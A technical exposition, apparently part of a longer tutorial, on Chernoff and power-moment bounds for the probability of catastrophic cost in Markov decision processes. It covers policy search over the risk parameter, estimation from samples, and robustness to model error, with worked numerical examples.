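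Bounding the two causes separately avoids the compromise. If A is the event that the disaster happens, then

P(J ≥ c) ≤ P(A) + exp(−λc) E[exp(λJ); no disaster].

The disaster contributes only its probability, 10⁻⁶, and λ can return to 2.31 for the rest. The total is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.6 times the true probability. For a fixed policy, the verifier can compute both terms on the ordinary states, using a standard recursion for P(A) and the exponential Bellman equation with the disaster's transitions deleted for the second expectation.

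Splitting helps most when the separated event is nearly always catastrophic by itself. Suppose the rare event instead costs 6 and has a probability of 10⁻³. It then causes a catastrophe only if at least four routine incidents occur in the same run, and the true exceedance probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Counting every such event as a catastrophe gives a bound above 10⁻³, whereas the ordinary Chernoff bound at its best λ is 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. The verifier also has to know in advance which events to separate, so splitting can't tighten the bound if the verifier receives only the value and not the model.

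### Capping the total

Capping the whole total at c would eliminate overshoot from every cause. Let J′ be the smaller of J and c. J′ reaches c exactly when J does, and its Chernoff bound is

P(J ≥ c) + E[exp(−λ(c − J)); J < c].

The second term vanishes as λ grows, so the capped bound tends to the true probability. For the underwater vehicle that always takes the strait, the true probability is 10%, and the uncapped bound is at best 77%. When totals above 10 kWh are counted as 10 kWh, the bound is already down to 12% at λ = 3.

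This takes a lot of computation because of the recursion. How much of the return trip's cost still counts depends on how much the survey used, so the verifier needs the augmented state, which records that amount. An ordinary recursion on the augmented state gives the exceedance probability exactly, so there is no reason to compute a bound.

Sometimes the augmentation takes no extra work. The patrol robot incurs a cost of 1 per step, so its step count equals its accumulated cost. A run's total cost reaches 500 exactly when the cost of its first 500 steps does, so the exponential moment of the cost over those steps is the capped moment. At λ = 1, the capped moment gives a bound of 0.667%, and the true probability is 0.664%. The uncapped bound is 9% at best.

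### Slowly decaying tails

The robot's uncapped bound is loose because its run length has a tail that decays only exponentially. In the continuous version, the cost has an exponential distribution, and if its mean is 1, it reaches c with probability e^−c. *Exponential decay in the mapping class group* (2011) works out the Chernoff bound for sums of such costs. For a single cost and c above 1, the best λ is 1 − 1/c and the bound is c × e^(1−c).

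The bound is therefore too high by a factor of e × c, which is 27 at ten times the mean, where the bound is 0.0012 and the true probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound doesn't fall to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ until c is 13.6, which is 36% higher. The bound is tighter for a sum of several costs. For the sum of ten independent costs of this kind and c = 30, the true probability is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound is 17 times too high, but it falls to 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ when c is 34.1, which is only 14% higher. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues similarly expect tighter bounds in MDPs with light tails, which they associate with rich reward signals.

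The method fails completely when the tail is heavier still. Suppose P(J ≥ x) = x⁻³ for every x ≥ 1. The probability that J reaches 100 is 10⁻⁶, but exp(λx) eventually outgrows x³ for every positive λ, so M(λ) is infinite.

A known maximum cost makes M(λ) finite but does not necessarily make the bound useful. If we count every cost above 10,000 as 10,000, B(λ) is at least exp(−100λ) because J is nonnegative, and at least 10⁻¹²exp(9,900λ) by the overshoot inequality at x = 10,000. Together, these mean that B(λ) is at least 0.75 at every λ. A finite MDP with a fixed number of steps always has a finite exponential moment, but that moment can be just as uninformative.

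### Bounds from power moments

Powers of the cost grow more slowly than exponentials. For nonnegative J and any k > 0, Markov's inequality applied to J^k gives

P(J ≥ c) ≤ E[J^k]/c^k.

In the heavy-tailed example without a maximum, E[J^k] = 3/(3 − k) for k below 3. The tightest bound is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, at k = 2.78, while the true probability is 10⁻⁶.

Philips and Nelson proved in 1995 that the best power-moment bound is never worse than the best Chernoff bound when costs are nonnegative. The proof expands the exponential in M(λ) as a power series:

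B(λ) = Σ w_k × E[J^k]/c^k, with w_k = exp(−λc)(λc)^k/k!.

The weights w_k are positive and add up to 1, so B(λ) is a weighted average of the power-moment bounds for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Freedman (2019) extends this result from exponentials to any function whose value and derivatives are all positive, in *Operational Interpretations of the Chernoff Inequality*.

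In the 1,000-step run, the best whole-number power is k = 23, which gives a bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 4 times the true probability instead of 7. With the added disaster, the best power is k = 12, and the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 9 times the true probability instead of 35. Separating the disaster still gives a tighter bound than either.

For a fixed policy these moments are not hard to compute. Let m_i(s) be the expected i-th power of the cost still to come from state s. The binomial theorem gives

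m_i(s) = Σ P(s′|s, a) Σ_j (i choose j) g^(i−j) m_j(s′),

where j runs from 0 to i and the values on the right are those with one step fewer left. To use the 23rd power, the verifier carries 24 numbers per state instead of one. With nonnegative costs every term is nonnegative, so rounding upwards keeps the result on the safe side.

*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tests language models on a textbook about randomized algorithms, includes a proof by Google's Gemini of the same result, along with reasons why people still prefer the Chernoff bound. High moments can be awkward to calculate by hand, and calculus can find the best λ because λ varies continuously. A stronger reason in an MDP is that, for powers of 2 or more, the best action can depend on the cost already accumulated, so a planner generally can't minimise E[J^k] using only the ordinary states,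 as it can M(λ). A verifier can still use exponential utility to choose the policy and then power moments to certify it.

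## Choosing a policy by its bound

A designer who can still change the policy wants the one with the lowest bound, which means minimising over λ and the policy π together:

min over λ and π of exp(−λc) E_π[exp(λJ)],

where E_π is the expectation when the agent follows π. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter. For each λ, the minimum over policies is ordinary exponential-utility planning, which a Bellman recursion solves, so what remains is a search over one number. Since planning at a given λ finds the lowest M(λ) of any policy, including those that use the history, the result is the lowest Chernoff bound that any policy has.

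### Several local minima

The search over λ is harder than for a fixed policy. Each policy has its own convex curve ln B(λ), but the planner's curve takes the lowest value among them at each λ, so it may not be convex.

Suppose c = 10 and the agent can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut has a cost of 20 with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise. The detour has a cost of 11 with probability 10⁻⁴ and 8 otherwise.

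| λ | Policy with the lower bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | shortcut | 0.050 |
| 0.69 | shortcut | 0.0020 |
| 1.15 | either | 0.10 |
| 2 | detour | 0.019 |
| 3.30 | detour | 0.0041 |
| 5 | detour | 0.015 |

A downhill search from λ = 2 ends at λ = 3.30 with the detour, although the shortcut's best bound is half as large. Alternating between minimising over λ and minimising over policies also stops there, because 3.30 is the best λ for the detour and the detour is the best policy at 3.30. The resulting bound is valid but higher than necessary.

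### Searching over λ

Moldovan and Abbeel fix an acceptable probability δ and look for the policy with the lowest Chernoff functional (the entropic value-at-risk), which is the lowest cost level that can be certified at δ. With θ = 1/λ, it is the minimum over θ of

θ ln E[exp(J/θ)] + θ ln(1/δ).

The functional equals the expected cost at δ = 1 and approaches the worst case as δ goes to 0, so a designer can set the degree of caution by choosing the probability δ instead of λ. Part of the motivation was that optimising a percentile of the cost exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large model.

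Let f(θ) be the lowest entropic value that any policy achieves at λ = 1/θ. This function never rises with θ, and each policy's curve falls at a rate of at most D/θ, where D is the highest possible cost minus the lowest expected cost. If successive values of θ grow by a constant ratio, f can therefore change only so much from one to the next. To know f within ε everywhere between θ₁ and θ₂, it is enough to use

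(D/ε + 1) ln(θ₂/θ₁)

intervals. With D = 100, ε = 1 and θ from 0.1 to 1,000, that is about 930 planning runs, each a full exponential-utility optimisation at one λ.

The published algorithm usually needs far fewer. It first computes the limits of f, which are the lowest worst-case cost (θ = 0) and the lowest expected cost (θ = ∞). Then it tries powers of ten in both directions until f is within ε of each limit, which took 10 to 15 runs in the experiments. After that, it repeatedly takes the θ with the lowest certified level so far and plans at the geometric mean of that θ and the next larger one. It stops when f falls by less than ε. The running time is at most proportional to hS²A/ε for h steps, S states and A actions. f doesn't depend on δ, so the stored values also work for other risk levels. An owner with a fixed catastrophic level can also use them, by computing exp(−(c − f(θ))/θ) at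 each stored θ and taking the lowest result.

The stopping rule only covers values of θ just above the current best, so the search can miss a better one. Suppose the only cost is a disaster of 100 with probability 10⁻¹³, and let δ = 0.01 and ε = 1. The search stops at θ = 10, which certifies a level of 46, although θ = 3.3 would certify 18. No θ between neighbouring values θ_a < θ_b can certify a level below f(θ_b) + θ_a ln(1/δ). To avoid missing a better value, the planner can keep splitting intervals until none of these lower limits is more than ε below the best level found.

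### Grid world and flights

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on a grid with a goal worth 35 and traps that cost 35. Every other move cost 1, and 7% of moves went in a direction the agent didn't choose. For 14 risk levels from δ = 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, the algorithm needed 97 planning runs in total. It found five different routes, which became longer and safer as δ fell. Pure worst-case planning (δ = 0) was useless here. Any move might end in a trap, so the policy acted at random.

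The second test was a model of US air travel with 124,791 state-action pairs. A state is an airport and a departure time, and the traveller either boards or waits. The delay probabilities came from flight records for February 2011. This model produced the two itineraries from Shreveport to Puerto Rico described earlier, one fast on average and one reliable, as well as others in between. At δ = 0.2, the traveller takes the same flights from Dallas onwards as someone who ignores risk, but leaves Shreveport three hours earlier to be sure of the connection.

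Across 500 pairs of airports and 15 risk levels, the whole computation took about ten times as long as ordinary expected-cost planning. Of 200 pairs examined, 72 had only two distinct policies to choose from, often because one of the airports had just one or two flights a day.

### Finding every policy that is optimal for some λ

A small change in λ usually leaves the best policy unchanged, so searching a fine grid repeats much of the work. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues avoid this by looking for the values of λ at which the best policy changes.

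The best policy changes at only finitely many values of λ when the number of steps is fixed and the states and actions are finite. The planner then chooses among finitely many deterministic policies that use only the state and the step. For each policy, M(λ) is a finite sum of exponentials, with one term per possible total. Two different sums of this kind can be equal at only finitely many λ, so the λ axis splits into finitely many intervals with one best policy each, and one policy remains the best beyond the last crossing. The paper calls this list of intervals and policies the optimality front. The underwater vehicle's front has two policies, always-strait and always-channel, and the best policy switches between them at λ ≈ 0.68.

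In theory, the number of switches could grow exponentially with the number of states and steps. But in the paper's random problems with a single decision, the average rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions went from 5 to 50.

To find where the best action switches, the algorithm computes how far it can change λ without skipping a switch. Let U be the gap between the entropic values of the best and second-best actions, and let R be the range of possible totals. The best action can't change until λ has changed by at least a fraction U/R of its current value. Starting from λ = 0, the best action can't change before λ reaches 8U/R².

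At the vehicle's waypoint, the strait uses 2.5 kWh on average and the channel uses 4, and the possible energy use ranges from 2 to 7 kWh. The first jump therefore reaches 8 × 1.5/25 = 0.48. The gap there is 0.55, so the next jump reaches 0.53, and the one after that reaches 0.58. Near 0.68 the jumps shrink towards zero, and the algorithm advances by a fixed minimum step until the best action changes. It can miss a policy that is best only on an interval narrower than that step.

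For a whole MDP, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. For each interval of λ, it stores the full distribution of the remaining total, and at each earlier step it splits the intervals wherever an action changes. In an example with two actions, the jumps required 22 evaluations, compared with 800 for a grid of the same precision.

The paper also proves a guarantee for the plain grid. If J is always within w of c, a grid with spacing 2 ln(1 + ε)/w gives a bound within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest. As with a fixed policy, the grid can end at ln(1/p)/x if J exceeds c by at least x with probability at least p under every policy. The vehicle's total is always within 4 kWh of c, and both policies on its front reach 11 kWh with probability at least 0.1. The grid can therefore end at 2.3, and 49 values are enough for a factor of 1.1.

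### The inventory experiment

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues tested their method on a shop that holds at most 10 items and can reorder at each of 10 steps. Demand is random, and the return is sales income minus storage and ordering costs. A run fails if its total return is at or below a chosen fraction of the best achievable mean. The front contained 20 policies.

| Policy | Failure at 1/4 of best mean | At 1/2 | At 3/4 |
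|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the front | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.26 × 10⁻³ | 8.78% |
| Chosen by the bound | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻³ | 8.78% |
| Risk-neutral | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.73 × 10⁻³ | 9.77% |
| Best history-dependent | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.47% |

The figures in the second row must be actual failure probabilities, because in the last column the first two rows are equal, and a Chernoff bound would be clearly higher than the probability it bounds. The paper describes the second row as the value obtained by optimising the bound, which could also mean the bound itself.

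At the lowest threshold, the policy chosen by the bound is almost five times less likely to fail than the policy that ignores risk. But it fails nearly twice as often as the best policy on the front, and 37 times as often as the best history-dependent policy. These gaps have two separate causes.

### A bound above the truth

The first cause is that the bound exceeds the true probability by different amounts for different policies, so ranking policies by their bounds can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the shortcut's disaster costs 100 instead of 20. The shortcut's best bound rises to 0.35. A designer who goes by the bound then picks the detour, whose bound is 0.0041, even though the detour reaches the catastrophic level 100 times as often as the shortcut.

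The remedy is to compute the exceedance probability of every policy on the front and pick the policy with the lowest. The shortcut is still on the front, because it is the best policy for λ below 0.15. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues obtain the first row of the table this way, using the distributions their algorithm has already stored.

Without this step, choosing by the bound can even be worse than ignoring risk. In the paper's second test, an agent walks beside a cliff towards a goal and earns more the sooner it arrives. The policy chosen by entropic value-at-risk had a return of 0 at the 5th percentile, while the risk-neutral policy had 0.53. (Another entry for this test must be a mistake. It gives the bound-chosen policy a 3.38% chance of falling, below the 3.72% listed as the lowest achievable.)

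### A policy that ignores the cost already spent

Exact evaluation doesn't help with the second cause, because no policy on the front depends on the cost so far. For the vehicle, exact evaluation replaces the always-strait policy's bound of 77% with its true failure probability of 10%, but the candidates don't include the policy that depends on the energy used in the survey and fails 5% of the time. Adding that policy and comparing bounds wouldn't help either, because its best Chernoff bound is 87%, worse than the always-strait policy's, even though it fails half as often.

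In the inventory test, the best policy on the front fails 20 times as often as the best history-dependent policy at the lowest threshold, but only twice as often at the highest. Part of that gap may exist because the front leaves out better policies that also ignore past returns. The cliff test shows no gap. Its agent receives a reward only when it falls or reaches the goal, so every run has the same total until then and knowing the history doesn't help.

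A designer who can track the accumulated cost exactly should consider optimising directly on the augmented state. This takes roughly the work of evaluating one policy, multiplied by the number of actions. With about ten actions and 20 policies on the front, it may take no more work than evaluating all 20. The front is more useful when there are too many possible cost totals to tabulate. The designer can then estimate each candidate's failure probability by simulation.

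Replanning during the run is a partial remedy that needs less computation. Once the agent has spent y, it minimises the bound again with the remaining budget c − y. This requires only a lookup if the planner has kept its tables for every λ it tried. After a 5 kWh survey, the vehicle has 5 kWh left. The channel always uses 4 kWh, so its bound tends to 0 as λ grows, and the vehicle chooses the channel. After a 7 kWh survey, the vehicle has 3 kWh left. The channel is certain to exceed that, while the strait has a bound of 0.96, so the vehicle chooses the strait. Replanning therefore recovers the 5% policy.

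Replanning also keeps the original certificate valid. Under the old plan, the expected value of the bound after the next step equals its present value, and switching to a new plan never raises the bound. The current bound is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale. It is at least 1 at the end of every catastrophic run, so its starting value, 77% for the vehicle, still bounds the exceedance probability. Replanning is not guaranteed to lower the true probability in every model.

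### Long horizons

In long runs, ignoring the cost so far may not affect how fast the failure probability shrinks. The main results come from investment, where failure means that the average growth rate of wealth over T years is at or below a target ℓ. The cost J is minus the logarithm of final wealth. The failure probability typically falls like exp(−kT), and the investor wants the largest possible k. As Pham (2014), in *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment*, explains, under suitable conditions the largest k is

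max over λ of (−λℓ − Λ(λ)),

where Λ(λ) is the long-run growth rate of the lowest achievable ln M(λ). This is exactly the exponent of the jointly minimised Chernoff bound. No strategy has a faster exponential rate, even if it reacts to the wealth so far.

In Pham's simplest example, the investor divides wealth between cash and one stock. Suppose the stock has an expected return of 4% a year and a volatility of 20%, cash earns nothing, and the target is 0.5% a year. Under the formula, the investor keeps half the wealth in the stock, which gives k = 0.005. After 100 years, this investor has a 16% chance of having missed the target, compared with 23% for someone who keeps everything in the stock.

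Policies with the same exponent can still have very different probabilities of missing the target. An investor who can trade continuously and borrow could instead adjust their investments to their wealth so far, aiming to finish with either exactly the target or nothing. The probability of missing is then 1.2%. It shrinks at the same exponential rate as the 16%, but after a century it is still about 14 times smaller.

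The result is harder to prove for failures than for successes. When an investor maximises the chance of beating a target, Markov's inequality bounds every strategy's chance of success from above. When the investor minimises the chance of missing a target, the inequality bounds only the chosen strategy's chance of failure from above, so the proof must also show that no other strategy fails less often. Hata, Nagai and Sheu (2010), in *Asymptotics of the probability minimizing a "down-side" risk*, proved the result for markets in which returns depend linearly on economic factors with Gaussian noise. Their theorem requires a stability condition on the factors and a target above the interest rate, since an investor with a target below that rate can avoid failure completely by leaving the money in the bank. The target must also be below the level beyond which the failure probability no longer shrinks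 exponentially. The strategy they recommend depends on T. A simpler version that doesn't depend on T requires a further condition, because its exponential moment can become infinite.

Nagai (2012), in *Downside risk minimization via a large deviations approach*, extended the result to markets that need not be linear or Gaussian. The proof requires Λ to be convex, which isn't guaranteed for a minimum of convex functions. Nagai derives convexity from the equation that Λ satisfies, while Pham derives it from the fact that an investor can mix two portfolios. An agent with a few discrete actions can't mix them this way, so these theorems don't automatically apply to a general MDP. They also assume that the probabilities are known, and *Asymptotics of robust utility maximization* (2012) notes that Pham's criterion doesn't account for uncertainty about the model.

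## When the model is estimated or wrong

The bounds so far depend on known transition probabilities, which let the verifier prove that a value of M(λ) isn't too low. In practice, M(λ) may come from sampled runs or an agent's learned value function. An estimate that is right on average can't support a certificate. With samples, the verifier can at best prove an upper bound on M(λ) that holds with a stated confidence, and whether that is practical depends on what else they know about the system.

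### Averaging sampled runs

The obvious estimate of M(λ) is the average of exp(λJ) over N independent runs. It is unbiased, but most samples give a value below M(λ), because rare, very costly runs contribute most of M(λ) and a typical sample contains none of them.

For the careful agent in the 1,000-step run, M(λ) is about 8,500 at λ = 2.31. In more than half of all samples of 1,000 runs, every run has 5 or fewer incidents. Runs with 5 or fewer incidents account for only 6.6% of M(λ), so the estimate of M(λ) from these samples is typically about 560. Putting 560 into the formula gives a supposed bound of 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, about half the true exceedance probability of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷.

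Searching for the best λ makes matters worse. At large λ, the costliest run dominates the average. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) calls this effect linearization. If the costliest run cost less than c, the estimated bound tends to zero as λ grows. For example, if that run had 5 incidents, the estimated bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at λ = 5, where the true Chernoff bound is far above 1.

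Rohwer and colleagues show that for unbounded costs the sample average is reliable only up to a critical λ. Above that value, the centre of the tilted distribution lies outside the range the sample covers. If J is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the centre is λσ² above the mean, while the largest of N runs is about σ√(2 ln N) above it. Covering the centre therefore takes at least about exp(λ²σ²/2) runs. At the λ that gives the tightest bound for a given c, this number is the reciprocal of the Chernoff bound, so estimating a bound of 10⁻⁶ takes on the order of a million runs.

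Standard error bars don't reliably show when the estimate is poor. They depend on the variance of exp(λJ), which is M(2λ) − M(λ)², so the sample has to be large enough to estimate the moment at 2λ as well. Rohwer and colleagues conclude that these error bars are valid only up to half the critical λ.

Taking the logarithm biases the estimate further downward. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) use Jensen's inequality to show that the expected estimate of ρ(λ) is below the true value unless the cost is constant. They simulate an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4. The estimates fall further short as λ rises, and the gap is still substantial with 500 recorded losses. At λ = 2, the highest value they try, the true M(λ) is 692, and reducing the standard error to 10% of that would take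 about 20 billion losses.

Bootstrapping resamples the recorded data, so it can't produce extreme losses that the data lack. Sadana and colleagues find that it underestimates the risk. They instead fit mixtures of Gaussian distributions, with emphasis on the tail, and use them to correct the estimate so that its median is approximately right. This helps an insurer set premiums, but an estimate with the right median is still too low about half the time. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate biases the estimate further downward, because it favours policies whose risk the sample happens to understate.

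### Counting failures instead

A verifier who can only watch runs has a simpler option. If n independent runs include no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Three million clean runs therefore certify a probability of 10⁻⁶. This is the no-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934.

Counting ignores how close each clean run came to the catastrophic level c. The exponential uses that information, but it may not give a tighter bound from the same data. Let Y be the smaller of 1 and exp(λ(J − c)). Y is 1 in every catastrophic run and positive in every other run, so its mean is at least P(J ≥ c). An upper confidence bound on the mean of Y is therefore also an upper confidence bound on P(J ≥ c).

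But no valid method can always report a bound below about 3/n after n clean runs. Suppose a method reports a bound below q whenever all n runs are clean, and the agent fails with probability q. The mean of Y is then at least q, so the bound is wrong whenever all n runs are clean, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is below about 3/n, this probability exceeds the allowed 5%.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, prove a lower limit on the guaranteed width of any valid confidence interval for the mean of a variable between 0 and 1. When the variable is always 0, their limit at 95% confidence works out to about 2.6/n. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) constructs an upper bound on the mean of a bounded variable, which becomes the Clopper–Pearson bound when every data point is 0 or 1.

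Bounding M(λ) itself, without capping Y at 1, is worse still. If the cost can reach 14 and c is 10, a single unseen run can contribute e⁴, or about 55, at λ = 1. After n clean runs, no valid method can then guarantee a bound on exp(−λc)M(λ) lower than about 160/n. So without further knowledge of the system, estimating the exponential moment from sampled runs gives no better bound than counting catastrophes.

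### Knowledge that makes samples go further

The exponential moment becomes useful when the verifier knows the structure of a run. Suppose they know that the 1,000 steps are independent and have the same incident probability, but don't know that probability. A thousand runs contain a million steps and about 1,000 incidents, which puts the 95% upper limit on the incident probability at 0.001054.

M(λ) rises with the incident probability, so substituting 0.001054 for that probability gives an upper bound on M(λ) at every λ simultaneously. The best Chernoff bound is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence. Counting catastrophes in the same 1,000 runs would give a much weaker bound of 3 × 10⁻³. *Estimating large deviation rate functions* (2015) studies how to use data on the individual terms of a sum to estimate how fast the sum's tail decays.

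This gain of more than a thousandfold comes entirely from assuming independence. If one run in 10,000 has a burst of incidents, the calculation is wrong, and a sample of 1,000 runs will usually not include one.

Known dynamics help in a similar way, because only the few quantities that remain unknown have to be estimated from data. No samples are needed if there is a proven limit on how much any step can multiply the exponential moment, like the one for the hurried agent. For example, if an engineering analysis gives a limit of 1.0091 at λ = 2.31, the bound on the probability of catastrophic cost over 1,000 steps is 8.0 × 10⁻⁷.

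It is hard to turn samples of single steps into guarantees for whole runs without knowing how sharply the dynamics can change between nearby states. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that existing methods usually rely on Lipschitz constants, which bound this change. They consider guarantees over many steps generally infeasible when the constants are unknown.

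Their own method certifies one step at a time. It guarantees with high confidence that, from all but a small fraction of the states in a safe region, the agent has a high probability of staying in the region at the next step. Multiplying these probabilities doesn't give a guarantee for a 1,000-step run, because the policy may lead the agent into the excluded states.

### Learned value functions

A reinforcement-learning algorithm can estimate the entropic value while it improves the policy. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022) studies an update that uses the exponential of the cost since the agent last visited a fixed state. The noise in this update can have infinite variance even when the current estimate is correct. Capping the exponential makes the updates converge, but to a value that is too low if the cap ever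 takes effect. Gradually raising the cap restores the correct limit, but the estimate at any finite time still isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

Researchers have recently worked out how many samples such learning needs in the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, consider the nested entropic value, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and discount factor d, learning the optimal value to within ε takes at least on the order of

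SA exp(λ/(1 − d)) / (ε²λ²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm's guarantee had 2λ in place of λ in the exponent. In October 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the factor of 2 by a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. The remaining gap is polynomial in 1/(1 − d).

The exponential growth also appears when the learner has only a fixed dataset. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) adds a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions of the best policy. Records from ordinary operation may contain very little data from the lead-up to a catastrophe.

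*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) proves that, for undiscounted totals over H steps, the number of runs must grow like exp(λG), where G is the largest possible total reward in a run. It also gives an algorithm that achieves this rate. The lower bound uses models in which a transition with probability about exp(−λH) decides whether the agent reaches a good state or a bad one. In the risk-averse case, the rare outcome is bad enough to contribute about as much to the exponential moment as all ordinary runs together. A learner therefore can't ignore this outcome, but needs about exp(λH) samples to see it.

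These rates are especially discouraging for rare catastrophes, which require a large λ. With nonnegative costs, certifying a probability δ takes a λ of at least ln(1/δ)/c. If step costs are at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − d), and the exponential factor is at least

(1/δ)^(1/(c(1 − d))).

For d = 0.99, c = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the exponential factor is 10¹². It is never below 1/δ, because c can't exceed 1/(1 − d) if the catastrophe is possible. So in the worst case, learning the value takes at least as many samples, in order of magnitude, as counting failures. Ordinary expected-value learning has no exponential factor, and the number of samples it needs grows like 1/(1 − d)³, which is a million at d = 0.99.

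Many real systems are easier than these worst cases, but a learned value function must still pass the supermartingale check, which requires knowing the transition probabilities or at least bounds on them.

### When the true distribution differs from the model

Suppose the verifier computes M(λ) exactly, but uses a model P of the runs that differs from the true distribution Q. A common measure of the difference is the relative entropy R(Q‖P), the expected value under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of a run's true probability to its modelled probability. It is zero when the two distributions agree.

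The Gibbs variational principle, which *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) uses as a starting point, links this measure to the exponential moment:

ln E_P[exp(λJ)] = max over Q of (λE_Q[J] − R(Q‖P)).

The maximum occurs at the tilted distribution. Dividing by λ gives

ρ(λ) = max over Q of (E_Q[J] − R(Q‖P)/λ).

If the true distribution is within relative entropy r of the model, the true expected cost is at most ρ(λ) + r/λ. For the careful agent at λ = 1 and r = 0.1, this bound is 1.82 incidents. Moharrami and colleagues cite this kind of robustness as a reason to use exponential cost.

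The guarantee covers the expected cost, and the probability of a catastrophe is far more sensitive. If the model gives a catastrophe probability p, applying the same principle to the event instead of the cost shows that the largest true probability q satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 0.1, the solution is q ≈ 0.012, so an event certified at one in a million may happen in more than one run in a hundred. The logarithm of q/p is about 9.4, but it adds little to the relative entropy because it is weighted by q, which is only 1.2%. About 250 runs without the event would support the same 1.2% limit at 95% confidence, without any model. To keep q below 10⁻⁵, the verifier would have to know that r is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

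A bound based on relative entropy covers the case where the entire modelling error falls on catastrophic runs, so it can be loose when the real error is much more ordinary. Suppose the careful agent's true incident probability is 0.00148 instead of 0.001. Over 1,000 steps the relative entropy is about 0.1, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.0096 on the probability of catastrophe, while the actual probability is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

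Rényi divergence penalises large probability ratios more heavily. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

and Hölder's inequality gives

Q(J ≥ c) ≤ (exp(D_α(Q‖P)) × P(J ≥ c))^((α−1)/α).

In the example, order 6 gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, close to the actual 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) uses this divergence to bound exponential moments under the true model by exponential moments under the assumed one. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses it to measure how strongly a rare event's probability depends on the model's parameters. The verifier still needs a limit on the divergence, which clean runs alone can't provide because they are compatible with a failure probability of up to 3/n.

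### Taking the worst case at every step

A sound alternative is to state which transition probabilities are plausible and let the recursion use the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to this approach, calls the collection of plausible probabilities an uncertainty set and suggests adjusting its width to the number of observations of each transition. If U(s, a) is the set for state s and action a, the recursion for a fixed policy becomes

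W_k(s) = max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) exp(λg(s, a, s′)) W_{k−1}(s′).

By induction, the result is at least the exponential moment under every model in the set, including models whose probabilities change from step to step. A planner who can choose the policy then minimises over actions. When each probability has a lower and an upper limit, the program can easily find the maximum by giving every next state its lower limit and then assigning the remaining probability to the states with the largest values of exp(λg)W, up to their upper limits.

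In the pump example with λ = ln 2, suppose that a sound pump wears out with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 per step. The worst case is 0.15 at every step, which raises M over three steps from 1.97 to 2.43. The bound on the probability of spending 5 or more rises from 6.2% to 7.6%.

Much more data is needed when the recorded steps can't rule out a disastrous transition. Suppose a single step might wreck the careful agent at a cost of 10, but this never happened in m recorded steps. The uncertainty set then has to allow a probability of about 3/m per step, or 3,000/m per run. A bound of 10⁻⁶ therefore requires more than three billion recorded steps, which is the same three million runs needed for counting. Only knowing that the transition is impossible, or much less likely, lowers this number.

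Large models also need wider sets, because all the sets have to be right at the same time. If a single state-action pair has been tried n times without a failure, the upper limit on its failure probability at 95% confidence is 3.0/n. Moldovan and Abbeel's flight model has 124,791 such pairs. A simple way to get 95% confidence for the whole model is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, which raises the limit for a pair with no observed failures to 14.7/n.

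The recursion also assumes that the worst case can occur separately in every state. Sets with this property are called rectangular. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that rectangular sets split the problem into small optimisations at each state and action, while sets that couple different states are hard to handle in general. For example, an underwater vehicle might travel out and back in a steady current of unknown direction. Whichever way the current flows, only one leg uses an extra 1 kWh. A rectangular set allows the current to oppose the vehicle on both legs, so the certificate has to cover an extra 2 kWh, which makes the bound valid but unnecessarily high.

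### Averaging over plausible models

A soft-robust method assigns probabilities to the plausible models, usually by updating a prior distribution with data, instead of taking the worst one. *RASR* applies entropic risk to both the choice of model and the randomness of the run. It proves that the calculation reduces to the ordinary recursion with each transition probability replaced by its average over the models, which takes no more work than planning with a known model.

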